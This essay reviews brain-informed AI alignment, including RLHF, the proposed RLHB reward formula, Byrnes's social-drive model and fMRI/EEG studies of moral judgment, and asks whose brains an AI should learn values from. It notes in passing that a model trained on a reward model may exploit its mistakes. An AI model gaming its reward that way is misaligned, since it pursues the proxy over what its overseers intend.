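# Whose brain should AI alignment learn from? Neural differences in moral thinking and the problem of combining them

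## What does it mean to learn values from brains?

Brain-informed alignment is the attempt to set an AI system's values using recordings of human brains or knowledge of how brains produce motives and moral judgments. It is a branch of AI alignment, which The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* defines as building systems "consistent with human values, intentions and goals". Its proponents tend to write about "the human brain" in the singular. But brains and moral judgments differ from person to person, so anyone who wants an AI to learn from brains has to choose whose.

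Suppose a woman stirs white powder into a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar. It is poison, and the friend falls ill. Two people, Mira and Tom, rate how much blame the woman deserves on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (a lot). Mira gives her a 1 because she meant no harm, while Tom gives her a 3 because her friend is sick.

Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, gave stories like this one to fifteen adults in a brain scanner. Blame averaged 2.1 for accidents and 3.7 for deliberate harm, but individuals varied. The right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ) is a patch of cortex above and behind the right ear that responds when people think about what others believe. Participants with a stronger RTPJ response while judging accidents assigned less blame (r = −0.66, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). With only fifteen people, this estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence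 interval runs from about −0.22 to −0.88. Young and Saxe had also predicted that a stronger RTPJ response would go with more blame for failed attempts at harm, but they found no reliable relation.

Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, gave similar stories to Italian volunteers and got usable brain scans from 42. They looked at regions that respond to seeing someone else in pain, including the anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded into the side of the brain. Stronger activity in these regions correlated with harsher judgment of people who had caused harm.

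Mira and Tom are invented, and the two findings come from different groups of people. But suppose both findings hold for them, so that Mira's RTPJ responds more strongly than Tom's, and Tom's insula responds more strongly than Mira's. An engineer wants to train an AI on both brains. Should it learn to excuse the woman, to blame her, or to give her a 2, which matches neither person's view?

### Targets and rewards

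An alignment target is whatever engineers train an AI to match or serve, such as people's ratings, a set of written principles or a brain signal. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) lists six properties that a good target needs. One is legitimacy, meaning that the people whom the model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it. Another is that people can inspect and interpret the target. Brain signals start at a disadvantage on both. Anyone can read a written principle and say whether they agree with it, but it is much less clear what it would mean to endorse a pattern of blood flow in one's own insula.

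Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values don't define a unique target, for three reasons. People disagree, so someone has to decide what the target should be. Someone also has to find out what people in fact want. The target also changes, partly because AI systems themselves change what people value. Brain recordings might help us find out what Mira and Tom each want, but they give no obvious help in deciding between the two.

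Engineers usually give a language model its target through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a model on good answers that people wrote. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started, since otherwise it may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

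The standard reward model assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Suppose answer A excuses the woman with the coffee and answer B blames her. If half the raters always side with Mira and half with Tom, the best-fitting gap is 0. The reward model then gives each answer a 50% chance, even though every rater had a firm view. Liu and colleagues count this kind of variation between raters among the method's basic statistical problems. Adding brain data would not remove it, because the brain data would differ between Mira and Tom too.

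### Three projects with one name

The most literal kind of brain-informed alignment trains a model on brain recordings. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) observes that what people write or say comes from their brain activity, much of which never shows in behaviour. For example, we can't tell from a rating of 2 whether the rater hesitated, or felt for the victim and set that feeling aside. If a scan picks up some of this, a model could learn it from the scan. One of Donoso's proposals, reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), adds a reward term taken from brain recordings to ordinary RLHF.

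Training on brain recordings requires hours of data from each person, collected while they judge or choose. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of how neuroscience might help make AI safer, calls for recordings of moral and social decisions in particular. It recommends ten hours or more per person because the signals are so noisy. Recording each person for longer also means that a fixed budget covers fewer people.

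A different project copies the design of human motivation and doesn't need recordings of individual brains. Its best-known advocate is Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem (the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas) starts out more or less random and learns over a lifetime. Genes specify the contents of the Steering Subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). It contains innate drives that play roughly the role of a reward function, for example by making pain bad and eating when hungry good. Some of these drives help produce compassion, spite and the sense of fairness.

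Someone who blunders in front of an admired scientist feels shame, even though no innate circuit contains the concept "scientist". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* sets out Byrnes's explanation. Circuits that he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, and keep whichever inputs improve the prediction. This links learned concepts to innate reactions, so the thought "I look foolish to someone who matters" comes to trigger shame. The hope is that engineers could build something similar into an AI so that it acquires kind motives rather than selfish ones.

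This takes a general wiring plan shared by humans, with almost nothing specific to any one person. Much of the evidence Asterisk gives for the theory comes from mice, songbirds and fruit flies, and Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It also says that the theory has little relevance to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like architecture. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that the approach is worth trying because if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. That may be right, but "human-like" describes both Mira and Tom, and it includes spite as well as compassion.

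The third project uses neuroscience to write down what humans basically value. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) suggests starting from affective neuroscience, the study of emotions that all mammals share and the brain systems behind them. A later paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), lists these values as play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. On one version of this view, human values consist of those mammalian values plus human cognition and several millennia of culture. The list includes only what each person shares with every other mammal. Mira and Tom presumably both have systems for care and rage, but they differ in how much each system counts and what happens when the two conflict, and the list doesn't cover those differences.

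Much of this work's appeal comes from an argument in the forum post *Neuroscience and Alignment*. It says that the human brain is a working example of a system with human values, so researchers should decode those values, or whatever generates them, "directly from the source". Alignment would then be a technical problem that needs little philosophy. One commenter objected that moral reasoning fits its surroundings as a puddle fits its hole, and might stop fitting if moved into a much larger brain. The post's author replied that finding out which conditions the values depend on is also a technical problem, which seems fair. It is harder to answer the objection that a scientist has to decide what counts as a value before finding one in a brain. Even with a complete map of Tom's brain, someone would still have to decide whether his reaction to the sick friend is part of his values or a distortion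 of them.

Mineault and colleagues propose copying selected properties, such as cooperation and the ability to understand other minds, rather than whole brains with all their flaws. They note that even choosing an exemplary mind (their example is Gandhi) raises hard philosophical questions. Copying only selected properties is sensible, but someone still has to choose them, using a standard that doesn't come from brain scans.

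### What a scanner can and cannot pick up

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which trail nerve activity by several seconds. In Young and Saxe's experiment, the question about blame was on the screen from seconds 26 to 30 of each trial, and they measured the brain's response from seconds 30 to 34. fMRI covers the whole brain and locates activity to within millimetres, but the machines are expensive and the person inside has to lie still. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast, cheap and wearable, but it locates activity less precisely and mostly misses structures deep below the cortex, including several regions that matter for value.

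Researchers use a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a judgment or mental state from a pattern of brain activity. They fit it on trials where they know the answer and test it on trials they held back. A decoder can use the fine pattern of activity within a region as well as the region's overall activity. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mechanics of Moral Judgments* describes experiments in which patterns in the RTPJ distinguished deliberate from accidental harm. People whose patterns differed more clearly between the two kinds of harm also forgave accidents more readily, according to *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*.

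Besides the RTPJ and the anterior insula, three regions come up often in this field. The ventral striatum, deep in the brain, responds to expected reward. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low behind the forehead, tracks how much a person values an option. It does this for such different kinds of goods that researchers speak of a common currency of value. The amygdala responds to things that matter emotionally, including threats.

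No region on this list does only one job, and Donoso cautions that inferring a mental process from an active region is not straightforward. Patil and colleagues call the pain-related regions in their coffee experiments an "empathy network" but stress that the same regions serve many other functions. When participants read how each story ended, overall activity in the network was the same whether or not anyone came to harm. A decoder that treated an active insula as a sign that someone was hurt would have been wrong about the stories where nobody was. Forgiveness is also not confined to one region. *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* (Patil, Calò and colleagues, 2017) linked people's readiness to excuse accidents to the volume of grey matter in a different region, on the left side of the brain.

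### Empathy and neurotype

"Empathy" covers both affective empathy, which is responding with feeling to another person's state, and cognitive empathy, which is working out what that state is. Psychologists also call the second ability mentalizing. *Neural Correlates of Receiving an Apology and Active Forgiveness* makes much the same distinction. In the coffee case, feeling for the sick friend pushes towards blaming the woman, while grasping her false belief pushes towards excusing her. In three surveys with between about 200 and 1,000 participants, Patil and colleagues found that people who scored higher on empathy or concern for others condemned accidents slightly more (correlations between 0.13 and 0.18 in size). The goal of making an AI "more empathetic" therefore doesn't specify whether it should judge the woman more or less harshly.

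Another set of terms describes differences between people. In *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity*, Zaneva, Coll-Martín and colleagues define a neurotype as a common pattern of neurocognitive functioning, with autism, attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and dyslexia as examples. A neurotypical person has the kind of functioning that a society treats as standard, and a neurodivergent person's functioning departs from that standard. "Neurodiverse" describes a group whose members differ from one another, so a single person cannot be neurodiverse. "Neurodiversity" also names a social movement and a way of thinking that both regard such differences as natural variation, not as defects in themselves.

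These categories are loose. Kassiane Asasumasu, who coined "neurodivergent", meant it to include epilepsy, post-traumatic stress disorder, multiple sclerosis and cluster headaches. Other writers reserve it mainly for developmental conditions such as autism and dyslexia. The dividing line is a social standard, which can change even if no one's brain does. People get these labels through diagnosis or self-description, which are based on behaviour and experience rather than brain scans. Two autistic people may differ more in how their RTPJ responds to an accident than an autistic and a neurotypical person do. Recruiting a good mix of neurotypes therefore makes a sample more varied, but does not necessarily balance it on the brain signal being studied.

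### Where the choice of people enters

The choice of whose brain to learn from comes up at four points, and at some of them people may make it without noticing.

Researchers have to decide whose brains to record. Young and Saxe scanned right-handed, "neurologically normal" adults aged 18 to 22. Patil and colleagues started with fifty healthy volunteers, excluded one who had taken prescribed psychoactive drugs and two who had moved too much in the scanner, and lost five more for technical reasons. These precautions are ordinary in a laboratory, but if the recordings were used to create an alignment target, they would also determine whose values are included. People who copy the design of motivation or list basic values face the same question, because their evidence also came from particular human or animal brains.

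Engineers then have to choose which signal to keep. If they reward an AI for matching strong RTPJ responses, people like Mira shape how it judges accidents, whereas people like Tom do if they choose the anterior insula. The wording of the question also affects the signal. Patil and colleagues saw more activity in the empathy network when participants judged how much blame an accident deserved than when they judged how acceptable the behaviour was.

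Brains also need to be matched to one another, since no two have the same shape or layout. Donoso calls such data "distinctively individual". Both teams fitted every brain to a common template and ran a separate task to find each region in each person. The search sometimes failed, leaving no data from that person for that region. Young and Saxe located the vmPFC in ten of their fifteen participants, and Patil and colleagues located the right anterior insula in 34 of 42. The method of matching can also determine whether a study finds an effect. Young and Saxe found the link with blame only when they used each person's own RTPJ; no region showed it when they searched the whole brain by comparing the same template location in everyone.

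The last question is how to combine data from different people. An aggregation rule turns many people's values or signals into one choice or policy, and averaging is the most familiar example. Some philosophers hope to get around disagreement by aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but points out that someone must still define what makes the process fair. With brain data, that definition would also have to cover the earlier steps of recruitment, signal choice and matching, because an aggregation rule can't give weight to anyone missing from the data.

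## How could brain signals train an AI, and has it worked?

Those choices matter only if brain data can teach an AI something that ratings can't, because scanning someone's brain costs far more than asking which answer they prefer. Engineers already collect thousands of these ratings cheaply.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Mineault and colleagues make that case under the name brain-informed process supervision. In ordinary process supervision, engineers reward a language model for taking good steps as well as for reaching a good final answer. This has helped with mathematical reasoning, but someone has to write out or check the steps, which is slow and expensive. A brain recording tracks a person's steps as they happen. It might show, for example, whether someone who gave the woman with the coffee a 2 had worked out what she believed or had averaged two gut reactions.

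The simplest way to use such recordings is to fine-tune a model until its internal activity while reading a story resembles the brain activity of people reading the same story. In a more ambitious scheme, a language model would produce hidden "brain tokens" representing what a person's brain would be doing at that point, then base its text on them. Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to help most where people struggle to label or explain what they do. They list moral judgment, a driver's split-second reactions, and states such as malice or sycophancy, which can differ from what a person's behaviour suggests.

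They also argue that nobody should start a large recording project before finding a niche where brain data beats behavioural data. They foresee two such niches, one where behaviour can't reveal the information at all and one where brain recordings deliver more information per dollar.

Brain data compares poorly on price with speech and other visible behaviour. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate is that a wide range of other visible behaviour carries at most about 10. Mineault and colleagues compared these rates with the speeds at which people had sent messages through brain recordings. The best result with fMRI was about 7 bits per second, and people spelling freely with EEG reached 1.3. (EEG can reach 17 if the person looks at flickering targets, but this has little bearing on what anyone values.) Implanted electrodes reached 13. fMRI is too expensive, because it needs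 a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet. That leaves electrodes in or on the brain, and functional ultrasound, which had reached less than 0.1 bits per second. Electrodes require surgery, so the people who have them are mostly patients, such as people with epilepsy.

These speeds measure how fast someone can deliberately spell out a message, not how much a recording reveals about their values. In RLHF, a choice between answers A and B carries at most one bit, but an engineer can get more information without brain data by asking the rater to explain the choice out loud. Engineers can also design questions that reveal how people's thinking is structured. Mineault and colleagues describe vision models that handled unfamiliar images better after training on people's judgments of which pictures are most alike, and collecting those judgments required no brain scans.

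So the stronger argument is the one about information that behaviour can't reveal. But researchers fit a decoder on trials where they already know the answer, usually from what the person said or did. If behaviour can't reveal a state, it is unclear how they would label the trials. They can partly solve this by creating the state themselves. For example, they can vary how much money is at stake and look for activity that tracks the amount, or tell people to lie and look for changes in activity. But a decoder that detects lies told on instruction may not detect lies that people tell for their own reasons. Checking that would take independent evidence about who was lying.

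### Adding a brain term to the reward

Donoso builds the same hope into a formula. In RLHB, engineers train a model to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to maximize J. E means an average over the training prompts and the model's answers to them. The score r(x, y) comes from an ordinary reward model. π_ref is a reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. The last term is RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

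The new term is B(x, y), a single number taken from a brain signal related to value, for example in the ventral striatum or the vmPFC. The weight α sets how much B counts, and with α at zero the formula is plain RLHF. Nobody can scan people as they read every answer a model produces during training, so a second model would often have to predict B from a limited set of recordings, and the AI would learn from those predictions.

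Donoso offers the formula as one option among several. Engineers could instead use brain signals of a rater's confidence to decide how much each rating counts, or penalise answers that provoke negative feelings. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of these options. Donoso argues that the idea is practical because adding EEG caps to rating sessions that companies already pay for should cost little extra.

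B depends only on the prompt and the answer. Mira and Tom can read the same answer to the same prompt and respond differently, but the formula gives B only one value.

In the coffee example, one answer excuses the woman and the other blames her. The raters are evenly split, so r is the same for both. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time. Maximising J multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^((r + αB)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.1 and a difference in B of just 0.2, the favoured answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Which answer is favoured depends on whose brain was recorded, though the formula doesn't include that information. If the recordings came from Mira, and her signal favours the excuse, the AI excuses the woman 88% of the time, but if they came from Tom, and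 his favours blame, it blames her 88% of the time.

B can easily be indexed by person, as B_i(x, y) for person i, but engineers would then have to decide how to use the different B_i's. They could train a separate model for each person, or give each person a weight and add up the results. RLHB as written leaves that decision to whoever turns many recordings into one B, most likely by some kind of averaging.

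Donoso gives two reasons not to worry much about this. First, brain data might give access to "universal mechanisms of human cognition", and so might even offset some of the cultural biases in text. Second, training a general model can rely on group-level statistics, whereas a device that responds to one user has to read that user accurately.

The first reason confuses the mechanism with its output. Even if everyone's vmPFC computes value in the same way, the resulting values can differ between people. Group statistics help against noise, but they also treat lasting differences between people as noise. Donoso recommends recording a reasonable number of people partly to "help prevent overfitting on individual brain patterns". That is good advice for a model that learns to recognise objects, but when the signal is supposed to carry values, an individual pattern may reflect a person's disagreement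 with others.

### Choosing which drives to copy

In Byrnes's approach, engineers would write the reward function themselves, using human innate drives as a model, so there would be no brain signals to average. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls these drives a "jumping-off point". Engineers could therefore change them, and someone would have to decide which to keep.

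In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes traces much of human social life to one hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its effects depend on whether we see another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
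| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes has floated giving an AI an edited set of human drives, for example by removing jealousy and status competition and increasing compassion, perhaps beyond the human range. But he also worries that the sense of fairness may grow out of the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case an AI without jealousy might not care about equality either.

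Because another person's suffering feels bad, Sympathy Reward motivates people to relieve it, but it also motivates them to look away, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. It even gives them some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from doing such things. If that is right, an AI with strong sympathy and no wish for approval could be frightening.

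People also differ in how strongly they feel these rewards. According to Byrnes, some people can't bear to see a friend suffer, while others "aren't too bothered". In a comment under *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak Approval Reward and weak Sympathy Reward. Sociopathy is a loose name for what researchers usually call psychopathy, a set of traits including callousness, lack of guilt and antisocial behaviour. In Byrnes's view, the urge to dominate others comes from a separate drive, which may be strong in some sociopathic people and weak in others.

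On this account, a psychopathic person has much the same brain circuitry as everyone else, but some of its rewards are weaker. An engineer who reverse-engineered the whole circuit would therefore still have to choose how strong to make each reward, and those strengths vary widely between people, so there is no single human design to copy. The circuit is also still a hypothesis, and Byrnes bases his claims about individual differences on how people behave, not on recordings from the hypothalamus.

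Gopal Sarma, Adam Safron and Nick Hay propose copying less. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, they add a layer between the reward systems that mammals share and human culture, made up of human elaborations on those systems, such as group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving. An AI would begin with this outline and refine it by watching and talking to people. With a better starting point, it would need fewer examples and so have fewer chances to do harm while learning.

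This at least lets individuals correct the AI's estimate of them. But a starting assumption helps some people more than others. Suppose an AI assumes that people give a certain weight to care, and counts that assumption as equal to ten observations. After it watches someone make ten choices, its estimate is halfway between the assumption and the weight that person's choices indicate. After ninety, a tenth of the gap is left. The further someone is from the assumption, the longer they have to use an AI that fits them badly.

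Sarma and colleagues call the poor reproducibility of findings in biology and psychology a key obstacle, and think the immediate next step is to organise replications of the most important studies.

### Training on moral judgments

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on the brain activity of people making moral judgments. The recordings came from a 2013 fMRI study by Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which participants read short scenarios, including deliberate and accidental wrongs, and rated the actions from 1 to 4.

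Karpov and colleagues used four models from the BERT family, which classify text and don't hold conversations. The largest had 864 million parameters, which was small even then. The team divided the brain into 1,024 regions and trained the models to predict each region's activity from the text of a scenario. They then compared models trained only on ETHICS, a set of test questions about whether actions are morally acceptable, with models trained on both ETHICS and the brain data.

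They judged the results by accuracy on ETHICS and by a brain score, which measures how well a model's internal activity predicts brain activity. To compute it, researchers fit a regression from the model's activity to the brain's on some scenarios, then use it to predict the brain's response to others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, with 1 being perfect.

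Neither measure improved consistently. BERT-large's brain score was 0.217 before any fine-tuning and 0.213 after training on both ETHICS and fMRI. The biggest model's score went from 0.271 to 0.273, and RoBERTa-large's fell from 0.173 to 0.156. Average accuracy for BERT-large was 62% with brain data and 59% without. For the biggest model it was 53% with brain data and 64% without, although the second figure comes from only three runs. Runs of the same model varied so much that none of these gaps means much. The models also predicted regions linked to moral reasoning no better than they predicted visual regions, which served as a control.

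Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, and Karpov and colleagues also call for more. Another possible reason is that the experiment barely tested process supervision. The team tried four ways of sampling the recordings: an average over the whole scenario, one moment in the middle, one near the end, and one at the end of each sentence. Only the last keeps any information about the order of a person's thoughts. So the result is a poor guide to what a modern model could learn from a large dataset. Still, the most direct test on moral judgment showed no sign of a benefit.

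The methods section gives neither the number of participants nor their diagnoses, although the original dataset includes autistic adults.

### What a brain score measures

Even a clear rise in brain scores would have been hard to interpret. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, changed which brain regions a model matched without training it on any brain data. They made six "experts" from each of three much larger language models, specialising in areas such as numbers, space or social life. They gave some experts extra training on text from their area and only instructed others to concentrate on it. They compared the experts with fMRI recordings of 62 people listening to or reading stories and sentences, drawn from three datasets of three, 49 and ten people. The description of these datasets doesn't mention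 diagnoses.

Each expert tended to match the brain regions associated with its own area better than the other experts did. This held on average in all eighteen combinations of model, method and dataset, and was statistically significant in twelve. The overall match with the brain hardly changed. So telling a model to think about people can make it more "social" by this measure, and a single score for the whole brain can fail to show the change.

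Inferring a model's values from its brain score is also difficult because researchers usually fit a separate regression from model to brain for each person. One model can then score well on both Mira and Tom, because one regression translates its activity into her brain's responses and another translates the same activity into his. High scores on both show that the model contains information related to what both brains are doing, but not that it would judge the woman as either of them does.

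### Speech and pictures

Brain data has improved models in other areas, most clearly in speech. Mineault and colleagues describe work by Moussa and colleagues, who fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The models got better at recognising speech and distinguishing sentence types, and they relied less on the raw sound. Donoso reports that recordings from eight people were enough for this, and that Negi and colleagues (2025) improved language models with recordings from six. Donoso's summary doesn't include the participants' diagnoses.

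This is good evidence that a few noisy brains can teach a model something useful. But speech recognition can be checked against a transcript, so if training on a listener's brain makes the model get words wrong, the researchers will find out and can discard that brain's data. Moral judgment has no such check on whether Mira or Tom has taught the model something true. Relying on so few people is also less reassuring when the subject is values, because with six people, each supplies a sixth of the data. Mineault and colleagues would go further, ideally collecting hundreds of hours of data from each of a few people. One project has already scanned volunteers while they watched about fifty hours of the sitcom *Friends*.

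*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to RLHB. Ten people with a mean age of 21.5 looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied, while the researchers recorded their EEG. The researchers describe the participants as healthy, with normal or corrected vision, and don't mention neurotype. Their best decoder used the two seconds of EEG that ended just before the button press, and predicted the answer correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

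They then used the decoder to decide when an image generator should try again. A person looks at an image, and if the decoder estimates less than a 50% chance that the person is satisfied, another AI model criticises the image, rewrites the prompt and requests a new image. The generator never changes, so this is not training in the RLHB sense, and the system learns nothing lasting about anyone's values.

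People were satisfied with more of the final images than the first ones. With GPT-4o's image generator, for example, the share rose from 65% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, so it is hard to say how much the brain signal contributed. If every new image had the same 65% chance of satisfying people, and they stopped as soon as they were satisfied, a single retry would raise the share to 88%. A fairer test would give another group the same number of rewrites and let them stop the process with a button.

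For people who can press a button, the button would probably work better, since button presses supplied the satisfaction labels used to train the decoder. Zhang and colleagues intend the system for people who can't, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech. That is a good reason to build it, but none of the ten participants had ALS, so we don't yet know whether the decoder would work for people who do.

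The team also asked participants to rate every image twice and discarded the trials where the two ratings disagreed, reasoning that an ambivalent person doesn't produce a clear enough signal. This is a sensible way to get a cleaner decoder, but it removes the trials most likely to contain hesitations that a rating hides. Donoso argued for brain data partly because it would reveal those hesitations.

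## How much do people without a diagnosis differ when they judge right and wrong?

Nobody can record everyone's brain, so an AI trained on brain data would learn from a few people but serve millions of others. This makes more sense if moral judgments look similar across brains. The best evidence that they do comes from Hopp, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*. They built one decoder for moral wrongness from some people's data and tested it on other people.

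### One decoder for many brains

The researchers started with 64 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose average age was 21. Each person lay in an fMRI scanner, read short descriptions of bad behaviour and rated how wrong it was from 1 to 4. The researchers used these scans to work out a weight for every voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. The decoder multiplies the activity in each voxel by its weight and adds the results to get a predicted rating. The team then tested it on 30 more people in Santa Barbara, 27 at Duke University and 30 at the University of Amsterdam.

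| Group | People | Pooled correlation | Within-person correlation | Typical error (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (Santa Barbara) | 64 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Validation (Santa Barbara) | 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 or 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Replication (Duke) | 27 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Generalization (Amsterdam) | 30 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1.03 |

The pooled correlation combines everyone's ratings and predictions. To do well on it, a decoder has to get each person's overall rating level right, so that a prediction of 3 means the same for one person as for another. The within-person correlation is calculated separately for each person and then averaged, so it tests only whether predictions rise when that person's ratings rise.

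Suppose Mira and Tom each rate four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The decoder predicts 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 from Mira's brain, and 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 from Tom's. The within-person correlation is 1 for each, but the pooled correlation is only 0.60 because Tom's predictions are 1.5 points higher than Mira's at every rating. That offset might reflect a difference in how they judge, but it might also come from their blood vessels or how they lay in the scanner. We can't tell from the correlation what caused the offset, and the cause matters if engineers want to weigh one person's signal against another's.

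The within-person figures are also less impressive than they look. The margins of error in a related test imply that each person contributed one averaged brain map per rating level, so each correlation rests on at most four points. Putting four averages in roughly the right order is much easier than predicting dozens of separate judgments. Guessing 2.5 every time, without the scans, would give a typical error of about 1.12 points, barely worse than the decoder's at Duke.

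The decoder is good at identifying which acts a person finds worse, but poor at estimating how bad they find them. In the three new groups, it distinguished a person's brain map for acts rated 4 from their map for acts rated 1 in at least 90% of people. It was less accurate at distinguishing a 1 from a 2, with success rates of 59%, 74% and 80%.

The table gives two within-person values for the validation group because the supplement reports 0.80 in one table and 0.90 in another, without explaining the difference. When the researchers rebuilt the decoder without the visual areas at the back of the brain, they got 0.86. All three values are well above the pooled figure of 0.60, so the within-person result is higher than the pooled one whichever value is correct.

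Hopp and colleagues tested whether the decoder only detects unpleasant feelings by applying it to scans of people looking at upsetting or disgusting pictures. Its output was almost unrelated to how bad or disgusted those people felt, with pooled correlations of 0.04 and 0.03. They also found that activity related to wrongness was spread across many regions, including the vmPFC, the left temporoparietal junction and the hippocampus, rather than concentrated in one spot that an engineer could record from.

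This is good evidence for what Hopp and colleagues call a "shared and distributed neural code". But it doesn't show that people agree about what is wrong, because the researchers compared the decoder's output with each person's own ratings. If Mira gave an accident a 1 and a broken promise a 4, and Tom did the reverse, the decoder could get a perfect within-person score for both, even though they disagree.

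### Loyalty, authority and politics

The stories in these experiments come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six kinds. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* lists them as care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, liberals are more sensitive to care and fairness, while conservatives emphasize loyalty, authority and sanctity more. If a decoder worked better for some of these concerns than others, an AI trained on it would learn some people's values better than others'.

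To check this, Hopp, Youk and their team averaged the decoder's response to each story across participants and compared it with the story's average rating. Across all the stories, the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 in the four groups. Among the loyalty stories alone, it was 0.01 in the discovery group, −0.37 in the validation group, 0.69 at Duke and 0.34 in Amsterdam. Among the authority stories, it was 0.25, −0.16, 0.58 and −0.25, in the same order. None of these eight correlations was statistically significant.

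Sanctity, which conservatives also stress, was the only kind of concern with a significant correlation in all four groups (from 0.51 to 0.95). The decoder worked well for care, fairness and liberty in the discovery group, but those correlations were all below 0.3 in the validation group and in Amsterdam. It is therefore too early to conclude that the decoder is biased against conservatives.

The general decoder did better on loyalty and authority in another of the supplement's tables, which gives within-person correlations. It reached 0.77 for loyalty and 0.85 for authority, about as high as for the other moral concerns. Decoders trained only on loyalty stories or only on authority stories did badly even on their own subject, at 0.18 and −0.03. The general decoder seems to predict how strongly one person condemns different acts of disloyalty, but not which of those acts people condemn most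 on average. This may be partly because there were few stories of each kind. Engineers who wanted to use the general decoder as a reward would have to test it separately on each kind of concern, since the overall figure doesn't show these failures.

In an earlier paper, *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) looked directly for political differences. They had 64 people judge stories like these in a scanner. These are probably the same 64 people as in the decoder's discovery group, since the number of people and the task match. If so, the two papers aren't independent evidence.

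Moral violations such as cheating on a test activated several brain regions more than breaches of convention such as drinking coffee with a spoon. These included regions that people use to think about other minds. But the finer patterns of activity differed between kinds of moral violation, so an algorithm could be used to identify whether someone was judging, say, a betrayal or an injustice. The responses also varied with how liberal or conservative people were, in ways that René Weber, the study's senior author, described to UC Santa Barbara as "complex".

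It is hard to estimate the size of such differences from 64 people. For example, an observed correlation of 0.3 between ideology and brain activity would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.51. People may also have acquired these differences through years of living among liberals or conservatives, rather than being born with them. Hopp and colleagues describe the brain's response to each foundation as "malleable by sociomoral experience".

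A questionnaire that anyone can fill in at home picks up some of the same variation. In the decoder's discovery group, people who said that authority mattered more to them tended to rate violations of authority as more wrong (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation was 0.40 for loyalty and 0.35 for sanctity. These correlations are only moderate and come from one sample.

Researchers also disagree about how to divide up moral concerns. In Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026), *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, participants watched a film rich in moral content in a scanner and made no explicit judgments. Other people rated how strongly twenty moral qualities were present from moment to moment, and the analysis reduced these qualities to four dimensions. Watching a film is closer to everyday life than rating one-line stories. But because the ratings came from different people,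 the method assumes that the viewers in the scanner saw each scene roughly as the raters did. It can find what viewers have in common, but it is not designed to detect individual differences, such as one viewer siding with the villain.

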